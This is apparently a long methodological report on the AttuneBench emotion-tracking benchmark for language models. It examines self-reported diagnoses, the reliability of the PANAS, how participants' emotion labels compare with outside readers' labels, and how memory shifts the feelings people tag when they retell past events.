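Evidence on ADHD is less direct, because the record checks mostly concern children whose parents answered for them. *Prevalence of Common Child Mental Health Disorders* compares parents' reports about nine-year-olds in Alberta with the province's health data. Agreement was moderate for ADHD (kappa 0.50) but much lower for anxiety and mood disorders (kappa 0.12). *When do parents report their child's administrative ADHD diagnosis?* uses a German survey of parents whose children had a confirmed ADHD diagnosis on file with their health insurer. Parents were more likely to mention the diagnosis if a mental health professional had made it. Paediatricians had made a larger share of the diagnoses that parents left out.

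In *How many suspected adult ADHD cases actually receive the diagnosis?*, Rosso, Perotti and colleagues (2026) followed 232 adults with suspected ADHD through assessment at a specialist clinic near Turin. A psychiatrist interviewed each of them over three or four sessions and, where possible, asked a caregiver about their childhood. The clinic confirmed ADHD in 72 per cent of those referred by another professional and in 57 per cent of those who came on their own initiative. Many of the others had anxiety or depression instead.

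The patients' own ratings of their current symptoms barely distinguished the two groups. On average, people with confirmed ADHD scored 36.0 and people without it scored 34.9. Those without ADHD felt about as inattentive and restless as those with it, so they had reason to think they had the condition. However, the clinic's patients had all sought or accepted an assessment, and people who identify as having ADHD but never see a specialist may differ from them.

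Adults can also under-report symptoms. ADHD begins in childhood, so diagnosing it in adulthood depends partly on what people remember. *Childhood ADHD and Its Adult Mimics* describes work by Mannuzza and colleagues in which adults with well-documented childhood ADHD often failed to recall their early symptoms and tended to report too few.

### Why accuracy depends on the condition and the question

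Autism is lifelong, and its diagnosis usually follows a long assessment that a family is unlikely to forget. Depression and anxiety come and go, and a family doctor may diagnose them in a short appointment. Maske and colleagues note that clinicians don't always tell patients about a diagnosis of depression. People also use "anxiety" for an everyday feeling, so some may tick it without having a disorder in mind. That would fit the low figure from UK Biobank, although no study here tested it.

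The wording and setting of the question can matter as much as the condition. UK Biobank asked its members about their health when they joined, in an interview that covered illnesses of every kind. *Anxiety and Depression in People with Eczema or Psoriasis* compares those interviews with family doctors' records for 230,047 members. Set beside the questionnaire described above, which was specifically about mental health, the results are strikingly different:

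| Source in UK Biobank | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| General health interview on joining | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| Mental health questionnaire | 14% | 21% |
| Family doctors' records | 21% | 18% |

Members were about ten times as likely to report anxiety on the questionnaire as in the interview. A difference that large is unlikely to be explained by the different subsets of members who took part, or by the diagnoses some will have received between the two. In a general interview, people may mention only the illnesses they think of as serious, or may not want to bring up their mental health face to face.

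Smaller changes in wording can also alter the meaning. *All of Us* first asked participants whether a doctor or health care provider had ever told them they had depression. A later version asked who in their family, including themselves, "has had depression", without mentioning a clinician. Keyes and colleagues had to combine the answers to both. The German survey asked whether a doctor or psychotherapist had ever diagnosed depression and then whether "the depression" had been present in the past 12 months. Someone with an old diagnosis and a recent low mood could say yes to both, even if no clinician had seen them that year.

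### Classifiers trained on public statements

Machine learning researchers faced this problem several years before AttuneBench. During the 2010s, many of them built classifiers to detect mental illness from social media posts. They needed thousands of examples of people with a condition but could rarely get clinical records, so they used public signals instead, such as a post in which someone announced a diagnosis.

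Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether classifiers trained on social media signals of schizophrenia would work on patients. They compared three signals: following accounts about the condition, publicly stating that one had it, and making such a statement that seemed genuine to clinicians who read it. They trained classifiers on each signal, then tested them on other people labelled by the same signal and on people whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia.

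The classifiers did well on the first test and poorly on the second. Ernala and colleagues gave two main reasons. People who discuss a diagnosis in public are not typical of clinic patients, so the classifiers had been trained on an unrepresentative group. It was also unclear what the signals measured, since someone might follow an account about schizophrenia because they have the illness, care for a relative who has it, or campaign about it. Testing a classifier on more people with the same kind of label could not reveal either problem, because the test labels had the same faults as the training labels.

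Later work supported the concern and found a partial remedy. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that depression classifiers were substantially less accurate when moved from one social media platform to another. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes classifiers that must base their decisions on the symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire. These performed better on datasets they had not trained on, but those datasets also came from social media, so the experiments did not repeat the test on patients. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) still lists the clinical validity of such models among the questions this research has raised.

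Unlike in this work, AttuneBench's participants reported their diagnoses privately on a form, and the benchmark uses the diagnoses only to group conversations, but the lesson about testing still applies. The gap in emotion tracking between the two groups appeared in all eleven models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. However, this does not show that the participants are in the right groups, because every model's results use the same grouping.

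### AttuneBench's diagnostic groups

Lubrano and colleagues also divide the group with diagnoses by condition:

| Group | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No diagnosis reported (six participants) | 107 |
| At least one diagnosis reported (five participants) | 93 |
| Of these, anxiety or depression | 73 |
| Of these, autism or ADHD | 43 |

The last two groups overlap. Together they contain 116 conversations, but only 93 were available, so at least 23, more than half of the autism or ADHD group, come from participants who reported conditions of both kinds. This overlap is expected because these conditions often occur together. Among the people in Broughton and colleagues' survey who reported an ADHD diagnosis, 60.8 per cent also reported one of depression and 66.7 per cent one of anxiety. But the overlap makes the groups hard to compare. The paper concludes from their results that the groups "differ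 qualitatively", yet at most 20 conversations come from participants who reported autism or ADHD without anxiety or depression.

One participant also contributed either 44 or 54 per cent of the conversations in the group with diagnoses. That group has five participants and 93 conversations. The two most active participants in the study contributed 50 and 41 conversations. The group must include exactly one of them, because five participants would have contributed at most 90 conversations with neither of them and at least 100 with both. The other contributed a large part of the conversations in the group without diagnoses. An outdated or missing diagnosis for either of them would change the comparison considerably.

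The paper's main text calls the six participants without a reported diagnosis "neurotypical" and contrasts them with those who have "any diagnosis". But "neurotypical" usually describes people who don't have autism, ADHD or a similar developmental condition, so someone with depression alone would normally fit both labels. The form also shows only that the six didn't report a diagnosis, and the research on depression suggests that this is weak evidence of not having a condition.

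UK Biobank gives a rough idea of the risk. Of the members who reported no mental disorder, 15 per cent described symptoms that met the criteria for at least one. If the same rate applied independently to each of AttuneBench's six participants, the chance that at least one of them had an unreported condition would be

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62

or about 62 per cent. UK Biobank's members are British and mostly older than AttuneBench's participants are likely to be, and its criteria covered only some disorders and relied on people's own accounts of their symptoms at any point in their lives. The true chance could be higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

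"Reported a diagnosis" and "reported no diagnosis" would be accurate names for the two groups. Lubrano and colleagues could also have asked on the application form whether a clinician made the diagnosis, what kind of clinician, when, and whether the participant still had symptoms or was receiving treatment. The answers would still be self-reports, but they would at least separate a psychiatrist's recent diagnosis from an old one or a participant's own suspicion. Participants completed short screeners for autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety after they were accepted, but the researchers formed the groups from the application form alone.

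## Can anyone check what a participant says they felt or wanted?

Nobody can directly check what a participant says they felt or wanted. Researchers can test whether the participant gives the same answer twice, whether their answers are consistent with each other, and whether other people who read the conversation agree with them. These checks reveal a lot of disagreement, especially about feelings, but they can't establish what the participant felt.

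### The case for taking the participant's word

Pareto's argument that only the participant knows what they felt resembles what philosophers call first-person authority. If someone sincerely says they are annoyed, we normally assume they are right. A friend who suspects that the person is really hurt would have to explain how they know better.

The best argument for this presumption is that the participant has more evidence. An outside reader has only the transcript, while the participant also knows how tense they were, what happened with their sister last week, and what they typed and then deleted. "It's fine, just work stuff" could come from someone who is bored, joking or close to tears, and only the participant can tell which.

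The argument is even stronger for what people want than for what they feel. People can misdescribe a feeling, but choosing one reply over another is a large part of preferring it. Chatbot users also judge replies by their own standards, so a model that predicts what they say they want is useful even if they misjudge their own emotions.

Stated preferences can be misleading. AttuneBench's participants compared two replies from the model with one they had just written themselves, so they would have known which was theirs. Some may have favoured their own reply because of the work they had put into it.

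### What privileged access leaves open

Participants have evidence about their own feelings that others lack, but they may still interpret it badly, forget it or record it inaccurately. To tag a turn in AttuneBench, a participant has to notice a feeling, distinguish it from similar ones, find the closest of 20 words and rate its strength from 1 to 7. Matching a feeling to a word and a number is an ordinary skill that varies between people. Two equally irritated participants might choose 3 and 5, and no one could tell from the data that they felt the same.

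These are honest mistakes, unlike a decision to hide a feeling. How common they are depends partly on the questionnaire.

### How the PANAS works

*Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (Watson, Clark and Tellegen, 1988) presents the PANAS, which was designed to measure two broad dimensions of mood. Positive affect is the extent to which a person feels enthusiastic, active and alert. Negative affect is general distress, including anger, guilt, fear and nervousness. A person can be high or low on both, because the two are not opposites.

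The team started with 60 mood words and kept ten for each dimension, choosing words that closely followed that dimension and had little to do with the other. People rate each word from 1 to 5, so the total for each dimension falls between 10 and 50. The instructions specify a period, which can be anything from "right now" to how the person feels in general.

| Period rated | Internal consistency (positive / negative) | Correlation after eight weeks (positive / negative) |
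|---|---|---|
| Right now | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Today | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Past few weeks | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.48 |
| Past year | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.60 |
| In general | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.71 |

Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency used here, is high when people who rate one word highly also rate the others on the same scale highly. The last column shows to what extent the people with the highest totals the first time had the highest totals again eight weeks later. That column is based on 101 students, while the consistency figures come from samples of several hundred.

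The low eight-week correlations for "right now" are expected, since a student who is nervous in September and calm in November should get different totals. Repeating the questionnaire weeks later therefore can't separate errors from real changes in mood. Internal consistency avoids that problem, but it doesn't show that a total is accurate, because someone who plays down every feeling will play down all ten words and still look consistent.

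Much of the evidence for the scale's validity also compares self-ratings with other self-ratings. A comparison with 61 psychiatric inpatients is more independent, because they weren't hospitalized on the basis of their PANAS answers. Asked how they felt in general, they averaged 26.6 on negative affect, compared with 18.1 in the main sample. So the scale picks up differences in distress between groups, but this doesn't show how accurately a person rates their feelings at a given moment.

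Most of the original participants were students, but later studies have found similar reliability in other groups. *The Role of Affect in Attentional Functioning for Younger and Older Adults* cites work by Crawford and Henry with a large sample of adults aged 18 to 91. *Feeling Better Before, Not After*, a study of women with eating disorders, used a ten-word version for momentary feelings and reported internal consistency of 0.91 for positive affect and 0.82 for negative affect.

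### What AttuneBench changed

AttuneBench uses seven steps instead of the original five, and splits the original's lowest option, "very slightly or not at all", into "not at all" and "slightly". This could be an improvement, because momentary negative feelings are usually weak. The average "right now" total for negative affect in 1988 was 14.8, not far above the minimum of 10. But totals on the new scale run from 10 to 70, so the published averages no longer apply, and the reliability figures may not either.

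A rough calculation shows how often a participant could reach AttuneBench's five-point threshold for a change in mood by chance alone. Suppose the new version has the same internal consistency as the original and proportionally more spread, which would make the standard deviation of positive totals about 11.9. The standard deviation of the error in a before-and-after difference would then be

11.9 × √(2 × (1 − 0.89)) ≈ 5.6

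If the errors are normally distributed, a participant whose mood had not changed would appear to gain at least five points almost 20% of the time. The true rate is probably lower, because someone who understands a word in an unusual way is likely to do so both times, and that part of the error cancels out.

The turn-by-turn tags are a bigger departure from the original. Watson and colleagues designed the PANAS to produce totals, in which quirks about individual words tend to average out, but a mood-shift tag is a single word. The reliability of one word from a scale of *k* words with internal consistency *α* is

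*r* = *α* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*α*)

This gives about 0.45 for how well an average positive word measures general positive feeling, and 0.36 for how well an average negative word measures general negative feeling. "Ashamed" may measure shame better than that, but we can't tell from the reliability of the totals.

The list also lacks words for some common feelings, including sadness, calm, relief and loneliness. Watson and colleagues treat sadness as a sign of low positive affect and calm as a sign of low negative affect. Low total scores can reflect those two feelings, but a tag can only record that a feeling is present. Participants who felt sad while discussing a breakup, one of AttuneBench's topics, would have had to choose a less exact word such as "upset" or leave the turn untagged.

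In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) studied emotions in customer service chats. Several people in their pilot said "relief" was missing from the list of emotions, so the team added it. They also provided an option for emotions that were not on the list. Participants sometimes used it for their own messages, but outside annotators never did. Readers may not notice that a list lacks the right word, because they don't know exactly what the person felt.

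### Tiredness, first answers and feelings that are hard to name

For a six-turn conversation in AttuneBench, participants had to give at least 120 yes-or-no answers, 72 answers comparing replies and 40 PANAS ratings. Questions about the whole conversation brought the total to about 240 answers, plus six written replies. Lubrano and colleagues acknowledge that this workload led people to keep their conversations short. It could also have led to careless labels, for example if a tired participant repeated the answers from the previous turn.

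The comparisons between replies can reveal some carelessness. Someone who prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A has contradicted themselves. Two of the eight possible sets of answers to these three comparisons are circular in this way, so a person choosing at random would contradict themselves in a quarter of turns. A much lower rate would rule out random clicking, but not a habit such as always choosing one's own reply.

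The timing of a rating can matter too, because people sometimes report stronger feelings or symptoms at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes four studies by Shrout and colleagues that found a small to medium effect of this kind, and a later study of several thousand students that found a strong one. Some evidence conflicts with these findings. In diary data analysed in *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data*, both the average answers and their spread differed between the first day and a week later.

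Only 11 of AttuneBench's 200 conversations were a participant's first, so any effect limited to first conversations probably changes the overall scores little. It would matter more for the three participants who contributed two, three and four conversations. Participants may also come to understand a question differently after answering it many times, which is more of a concern for the participant who completed 50 conversations.

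Some people find it hard to identify and describe their feelings, a trait known as alexithymia. It is more common among autistic people and people with depression than in the general population. Someone with alexithymia might notice that they are tense without knowing whether they are angry or afraid, and choose "upset" in either case.

This may also explain why models predicted emotion tags less accurately for participants who reported a diagnosis. The models may have misread these participants, or the participants' tags may have been less precise. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the PANAS may not suit the way these participants express emotion. None of the standard questionnaires in the participants' profiles measures alexithymia, so these explanations are hard to separate using the data.

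AttuneBench asks participants how clear their emotions were during the conversation, but the answer options combine what the person felt ("Mixed or conflicted") with how openly they expressed it ("Implied or indirect"). A participant who knew they were ashamed but only hinted at it would choose "Implied or indirect".

### Attitudes that participants rated once

Before their first conversation, participants chose one of seven options for how they felt about each of the 50 topics. They also rated how trustworthy and helpful they found language models, each from 1 to 5. Participants are the best people to ask about their own attitudes, but their answers have some of the same weaknesses as reports of feelings.

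Participants answered only one question about each attitude, and answered it once. There are no related questions or repeat answers to compare, so neither kind of reliability reported for the PANAS can be calculated. Some answer options are also imprecise. "Worried/Angry" covers both someone who fears for their job and someone who is furious with their employer.

Attitudes usually last longer than moods, but a single rating can still reflect a bad day or something in the news. Even when people rated how they felt in general on all ten PANAS words, their totals correlated at only about 0.7 with their totals eight weeks later. Attitudes to language models seem especially likely to change during this study, since some participants went on to have dozens of conversations with them. Asking the same questions again at the end would have taken a few minutes.

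The topic ratings have little effect on the current scores. Lubrano and colleagues used them to confirm that participants had a range of positive and negative reactions. They also considered using the ratings, along with participants' mood, to assign each person a topic. If a future version does this, errors in the ratings will affect which conversations the benchmark contains.

### When outsiders label the emotions

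*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well other people can read a writer's emotions. The team collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts. The team combined the labels within each group by majority vote and scored them against the writers' own labels.

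| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 (28 labels) | F1 (7 broader groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who matched the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People who did not match | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

F1 combines precision (the share of assigned labels that were right) and recall (the share of the author's labels that were found), and the figures are averages across emotions. The models scored higher than people because they had higher recall. They tended to assign more labels, and their precision was no better than that of the matched annotators. Merging similar emotions into seven groups raised every score, but a lot of disagreement remained.

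Two team members also looked for labels that the authors could not reasonably have meant, and a third settled disagreements. They flagged 9.2 per cent of the authors' labels but kept them in the analysis because nobody could verify what the authors had felt. This was sensible, since removing every surprising label would have made outsiders look more accurate than they were.

The authors labelled the emotions they thought a post expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it. Someone who felt miserable could write a cheerful post and truthfully label it "joy". The study therefore shows that outsiders often miss an author's intended meaning, and hidden feelings should be even harder to detect.

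*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares speakers' ratings of their own valence and activation (also called arousal) with observers' ratings in two collections of recordings. Its measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Recordings | When speakers rated themselves | Agreement on activation | Agreement on valence |
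|---|---|---|---|
| Unscripted monologues | Straight after speaking | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| Acted conversations | After watching the recording | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Observers of the unscripted monologues could see and hear the speakers, yet their ratings of activation were essentially unrelated to the speakers' own. AttuneBench's Emotion VA score requires models to judge arousal from text alone. El-Tawil and colleagues note that people convey activation mainly through their voice, so a transcript leaves out the most useful evidence.

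The much higher agreement for the acted conversations could be due to the acting, the timing or both. Speakers who watch a recording of themselves see what the observers see, and may start to judge their feelings by how they look on screen. AttuneBench's participants likewise revised their tags while rereading the conversation. This could correct mistakes, but it could also pull the tags towards what the text suggests. The tags would then be easier for a model to predict, though not necessarily more accurate.

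Valence was much easier to predict when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. In the monologues, agreement between a language model's predictions and the speakers' ratings reached 0.8 for the most personally significant material and was close to zero for the least significant. But the same model had judged how significant the material was, and the team checked only a tenth of those judgements by hand.

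The study by Labat and colleagues is closer to AttuneBench, because its 179 participants were led to believe they were writing to a chatbot, although a person was typing the replies. Each participant labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled one conversation per participant. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the outsiders' agreement with one another was 0.61, but their average agreement with participants was 0.21.

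Participants often reported fear or relief that the outsiders missed. The outsiders also often saw gratitude that participants did not report, probably because the outsiders took a polite "thank you" as a sign of emotion. But participants were acting out invented customer service problems, so these results may not carry over to conversations about their own lives.

In the most direct test, AttuneBench's pilot, three annotators tried to predict what participants had reported in seven conversations. Their F1 scores for emotion tags were between 0.17 and 0.19. The best model scored 0.14, though on all 200 conversations. The annotators predicted between 74 and 81 per cent of participants' preferred behaviours, while the models averaged 80 per cent on the same seven. The annotators predicted participants' choices between replies 50 to 72 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is no better than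 guessing.

The annotators also disagreed with one another. On average, two annotators chose the same reply 58 per cent of the time, and of the emotion tags that either one used on a turn, both used only 22.5 per cent. The AttuneBench team therefore had no clear consensus among outsiders that could have replaced the participants' labels.

Outsiders are more reliable when they judge things they can see. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts assess 200 supportive conversations. On a similar scale of agreement, the experts typically reached 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences. AttuneBench includes similar questions about what the original model did, and an outsider could reasonably check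 participants' answers to the more concrete ones.

### Why disagreement doesn't show who is wrong

The figures in these studies could arise because outsiders read emotions badly, or because authors labelled their own posts carelessly and outsiders read them well. Li and colleagues conclude that outside labels fail to capture what authors express, but they assume that the authors' own labels are correct.

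A simple example shows why the amount of agreement can't settle this. Suppose a participant answers a yes-or-no question about their feelings correctly with probability *p*, an outsider does so with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the participant is right 90 per cent of the time and the outsider 80 per cent, they agree 74 per cent of the time. The figure is the same if their accuracy rates are swapped, so we can't tell from the agreement rate which of them is more accurate.

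Adding more outsiders doesn't solve the problem, because they all read the same transcript and can all make the same mistake. If a participant jokes to hide distress, ten readers may agree that the participant was amused. The high agreement among outsiders in the customer service study could mean that they were accurate, or only that they interpreted polite phrases the same way.

A participant and an outsider can also disagree without either being wrong. The participant may be describing what they felt while the outsider describes what the message expressed, or the two may use different words for the same feeling.

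The way a participant's tag differs from an outside reader's interpretation can still help show whether the tag is a mistake. If a participant writes that they are furious but tags the turn "excited", they more likely chose the wrong tag than felt something no reader could detect. If they tag an ordinary message "nervous", they probably know something the reader doesn't. A benchmark team could flag cases like the first and report scores both including and excluding them, without treating the reader's interpretation as correct.

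### One participant, asked twice

Another way to test a label is to ask the same person again. This happened by accident in AttuneBench's pilot, when one annotator had to predict their own earlier labels. That annotator had supplied 41 of the benchmark's 200 conversations, so their consistency matters more than most annotators' does.

| Label | Match with their own earlier labels | Average match with the other six participants |
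|---|---|---|
| Preferred behaviour | 80.5% | 73.4% |
| Choice between replies | 60.0% | 63.6% |

The annotator predicted their own preferred behaviours only about seven percentage points more accurately than those of strangers in other conversations. They predicted their own choices between replies slightly less accurately than strangers' choices. If people's direct access to their own feelings and wants produced stable answers, we would expect a larger advantage.

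However, this is very little data. If the conversation had the minimum of five turns, it included 15 choices between replies, and the annotator matched nine of them. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 36 and 80 per cent.

The task also differed from a proper retest, because the annotator was trying to predict their earlier answers rather than say again what they had wanted. They may have forgotten the conversation, changed their mind about what a good reply looks like, or labelled it carelessly the first time. They also failed to reproduce their rating of how well the replies had fitted their needs, but the comparison counted only exact matches, so the rating could have moved one step on the four-step scale or reversed completely. The result is a reason to measure consistency properly, but one conversation is not enough to calculate an error rate for the whole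 benchmark.

A study could separate some of these explanations by asking participants a few of the same questions twice in one sitting, far enough apart that they would not just remember their answers. Differences would mostly reflect carelessness or real uncertainty, because participants' views would have had little time to change. A few weeks later, participants could label some of their conversations again without seeing their first labels. If they were consistent within the sitting but not after several weeks, forgetting or a change of mind would be the more likely cause.

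The delayed repeats would be most useful for preferences, because participants could read the replies again and make a fresh choice. They would be less useful for feelings, because participants could only report what they remember or infer from the transcript. Repeats also wouldn't reveal a consistent mistake, since someone who always mistakes shame for irritation would give the same wrong tag each time.

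Two conversations from each of the 11 participants would be enough for a first estimate and would show whether some people are much less consistent than others. If participants who reported a diagnosis repeated their emotion tags less consistently than the rest, some of the gap in the models' accuracy could come from the labels rather than the models.

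## What changes when a past event is told as if it were happening now?

A participant can know exactly what they feel and still leave a misleading label if the conversation gives readers the wrong idea about when events happened. Lubrano and colleagues know from informal feedback that some AttuneBench conversations describe past events in the present tense, but they don't know how many. Their published questions to participants don't cover when events happened, so nobody can identify these conversations among the 200.

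Telling a past event in the present tense is harmless if the date is clear. Someone can write "So two years ago my boss calls me in and says I'm finished", and every reader will know that the story is old. Readers mistake a past event for a current one when nothing else in the text shows when it happened. The feedback could describe conversations with or without such clues, so even an exact count of these conversations would not show how many could mislead a model.

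### How random topics lead to old stories

Topics were assigned at random and no participant got the same topic twice, so the participant who contributed 50 conversations would have covered all 50 topics. These include debt, illness, breakups, religious conversion and nonmonogamy, and few people are dealing with all of these at once.

Participants can discuss many of the topics, such as television or climate policy, with only an opinion. But a conversation about breakups usually requires a breakup to talk about, and someone who has been married for ten years can only describe an old one. An old breakup still satisfies the instruction to discuss actual experiences. Telling it as current may have made the conversation easier, because a chatbot can do more for someone with a current problem than for someone who solved it years ago. Participants could swap a distressing topic, but those who had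 nothing new to say may not have thought to use that option.

Random assignment creates this problem no matter how many conversations a person has. If a participant has a current concern in 15 of the 50 topics, each topic they receive has a 30 per cent chance of being one of those 15, whether they hold two conversations or 50.

SENSE-7 and EmoHarbor avoided this by letting participants bring their own tasks or problems. This narrows coverage, since people rarely volunteer to talk about subjects that don't currently affect them. Lubrano and colleagues considered assigning topics by mood and attitude, but that would not have solved the problem, because a person can feel sad about breakups in general without going through one.

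### Three times in one conversation

A label in AttuneBench involves three points in time: when the event happened, when the participant told the model about it, and when they rated their feelings. The telling and the rating took place in one sitting, but the event could be a quarrel from an hour earlier or something that happened years before.

Take someone who lost their job two years ago. They were frightened at the time, but they found a better job within months and now see the episode as the start of a more successful career. When the software assigns them the topic of careers, they write "my boss just let me go". Thinking about it makes them feel determined, so they tag the turn "determined". An evaluated model reads the message and predicts "scared". The other labels could diverge in the same way:

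| Label | What this participant might report | What the text suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mood-shift tag | "Determined" | "Scared" |
| Preferred behaviour | No advice | Advice on what to do next |
| Preferred reply | One that recognises what they got through | One about severance pay and job applications |
| Goal of the conversation | To sort out their feelings | To think through options |

The model's Emotion F1 for that turn is zero. It gets a little credit on Emotion VA because fear and determination are both fairly high in arousal, but they differ greatly in pleasantness. The model also loses points if it predicts that the participant wanted advice, or that they preferred the more practical reply.

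More careful reading would not help. A second participant who really did lose their job that morning could write the same words and tag the turn "scared". The evaluated model would have identical text in both cases, so any single word it predicted would be wrong for at least one of them. Predicting both words each time would earn an F1 of 0.67 for each participant, but no prediction could be fully right for both participants.

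Some of the questions also don't make clear which time they refer to. For example, participants comparing two replies might have to answer "Which response better understands how you felt?" Someone retelling an old job loss could answer for the day it happened or for the moment of telling. The PANAS is clearer because it measures the participant's mood when they fill it in. A model that expects a frightened, newly unemployed person will probably get that mood wrong as well.

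The question about goals has only one option that covers looking back on something that is over, which is "Other". Still, the best model's answers overlapped with participants' stated goals by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a complete match. That makes it unlikely that most of the stated goals conflict with the transcripts, unless the model did well just by choosing popular answers.

### How feelings about an event change

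People's reports of what they are feeling often differ from their reports of feelings they are not having at the time. *Belief and Feeling* (Robinson and Clore, 2002) explains this by distinguishing emotion, which belongs to a particular moment and setting, from beliefs about emotion, which are more general. Someone tagging an old job loss might choose "scared" partly because they believe that losing a job is frightening.

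Beliefs about oneself can have a similar effect. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) found evidence in three studies, with 69, 37 and 44 participants, that self-esteem influences how people report their emotions. A participant who thinks of themselves as resilient might therefore choose the tag "determined" regardless of how they felt that day.

Researchers need to question the same people more than once to find out how far present, past and remembered feelings differ. Castillo, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimating the intensity of negative feelings in autobiographical memory*, analysed two surveys that did this. In one, 769 Americans rated six feelings about the attacks of 11 September 2001, including fear and anger, within two weeks. About a year later they rated both their current feelings and what they remembered feeling at first. In the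 other, 726 people rated their stress from 17 sources during the Covid-19 pandemic, and about 13 months later rated both their current stress and the stress they remembered. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | 11 September attacks | Covid-19 stress |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at the time | 3.45 | 2.30 |
| Felt about a year later | 2.81 | 2.11 |
| Remembered about a year later | 3.76 | 2.40 |

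In the survey about the attacks, people felt less distressed after a year than they had at first, but they remembered their initial distress as greater than they had reported at the time. Their ratings of present and remembered distress were almost a full point apart on a five-point scale, and neither matched the original rating. A participant retelling an old event could tag either the present feeling or the remembered one.

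People may remember private losses more accurately. Castillo and colleagues describe a study by Safer and others in which widowed people recalled their grief four and a half years after first rating it. On average, they remembered it as only 2.1 per cent less intense than they had reported. But large individual errors can cancel out in an average. A study of reactions to Britain's vote to leave the European Union also found no significant average difference, yet 46.9 per cent of participants overestimated their earlier feelings and 42.7 per cent underestimated them.

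A change in the kind of feeling matters more for AttuneBench than a change in its strength, because the emotion measures in the composite compare only the tagged words, not their intensity. Words seem to be less stable than ratings. In an earlier analysis of the same survey about the attacks, Hirst and others examined how people described their feelings in their own words. Castillo and colleagues report that the descriptions after a year were similar to the originals only about 40 per cent of the time.

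Hoehne and Zimprich (2025) studied more ordinary events in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*. They asked 2,163 adults to recall up to three positive and three negative events from more than a year earlier, and to say whether their feelings about each had changed.

| Feeling about the event today | Negative events | Positive events |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as when it happened | 47.9% | 62.0% |
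| Weaker | 30.5% | 10.3% |
| Stronger | 13.6% | 25.6% |
| Now the opposite | 8.0% | 2.1% |

The participant who now feels determined about losing their job would be among the 8.0 per cent. Such complete reversals are uncommon, and for nearly half of the negative events, a reader who assumed that the feeling had not changed would have been about right. However, people judged the change by looking back, which is prone to error. When Hoehne and Zimprich instead compared separate ratings of each feeling then and now, 39.7 per cent of negative feelings had weakened and 10.0 per cent had reversed.

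Bad feelings begin to fade faster than good ones within 12 hours of an event, according to research summarised in *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias*. The gap then holds steady for about three months before growing. An event from last week may therefore already feel different from how it did at the time, although the largest differences should come from much older events. In *Grief and Avoidant Death Attitudes Combine to Predict the Fading Affect Bias*, unpleasant feelings had faded more for older events, while the age of a pleasant event made no clear difference.

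Most people don't expect this pattern. Participants in the studies reported in *Time heals all wounds?* thought negative feelings would outlast positive ones and a bad event would feel just as bad a week later. A human reader who knew the real date of the job loss might still expect too much fear, so adding dates to the transcripts would not remove every error.

### When retelling brings the feeling back

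"Determined" is arguably still the right label, because AttuneBench is meant to test whether a model can follow a person's feelings during a conversation. If the participant felt determined while typing, the tag is accurate, even though they were afraid two years earlier.

Retelling can also make someone feel bad again. Williams, Ford and Kensinger (2022), in *The power of negative and positive episodic memories*, conclude from a review of research that recalling the high and low points of one's life often affects current mood. So a participant who describes an old job loss and tags "scared" may feel afraid while writing, in which case the text and the tag agree.

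*Tell me all about it* (Andrade, IJdema and colleagues, 2022) used the PANAS, a mood questionnaire, to measure how recalling memories affects mood. In two experiments, 68 students recalled three of their worst memories for a minute each and then went through them again. Some described the memories aloud into a voice recorder, and others pictured them silently. Negative feeling rose and positive feeling fell in both groups. A third experiment, in which 40 students recalled happy memories, found no change in mood. None of the experiments included a group that recalled nothing, so the sessions themselves could have lowered people's mood, but the result for happy memories makes that less likely.

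The students also rated how emotional each memory made them feel, from 0 to 10. For the bad memories, 10 meant "as bad as if it was happening right now". Across the three experiments, the average was 7.2 for students who pictured their memories and 5.3 for those who described them. Typing a story to a chatbot is closer to describing than to picturing, so these results suggest a retold event usually produces a real but weaker feeling. The effect in AttuneBench could be weaker still, because these students chose their most upsetting memories, while a random topic may bring up only a mild one.

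Participants may also have told the story many times before. *A Fading Affect Bias First* describes research linking frequent retelling to a larger gap between how fast bad and good feelings fade, especially when the listener responds. If someone has often told friends about a bad experience, it may upset them much less by the time they tell a model.

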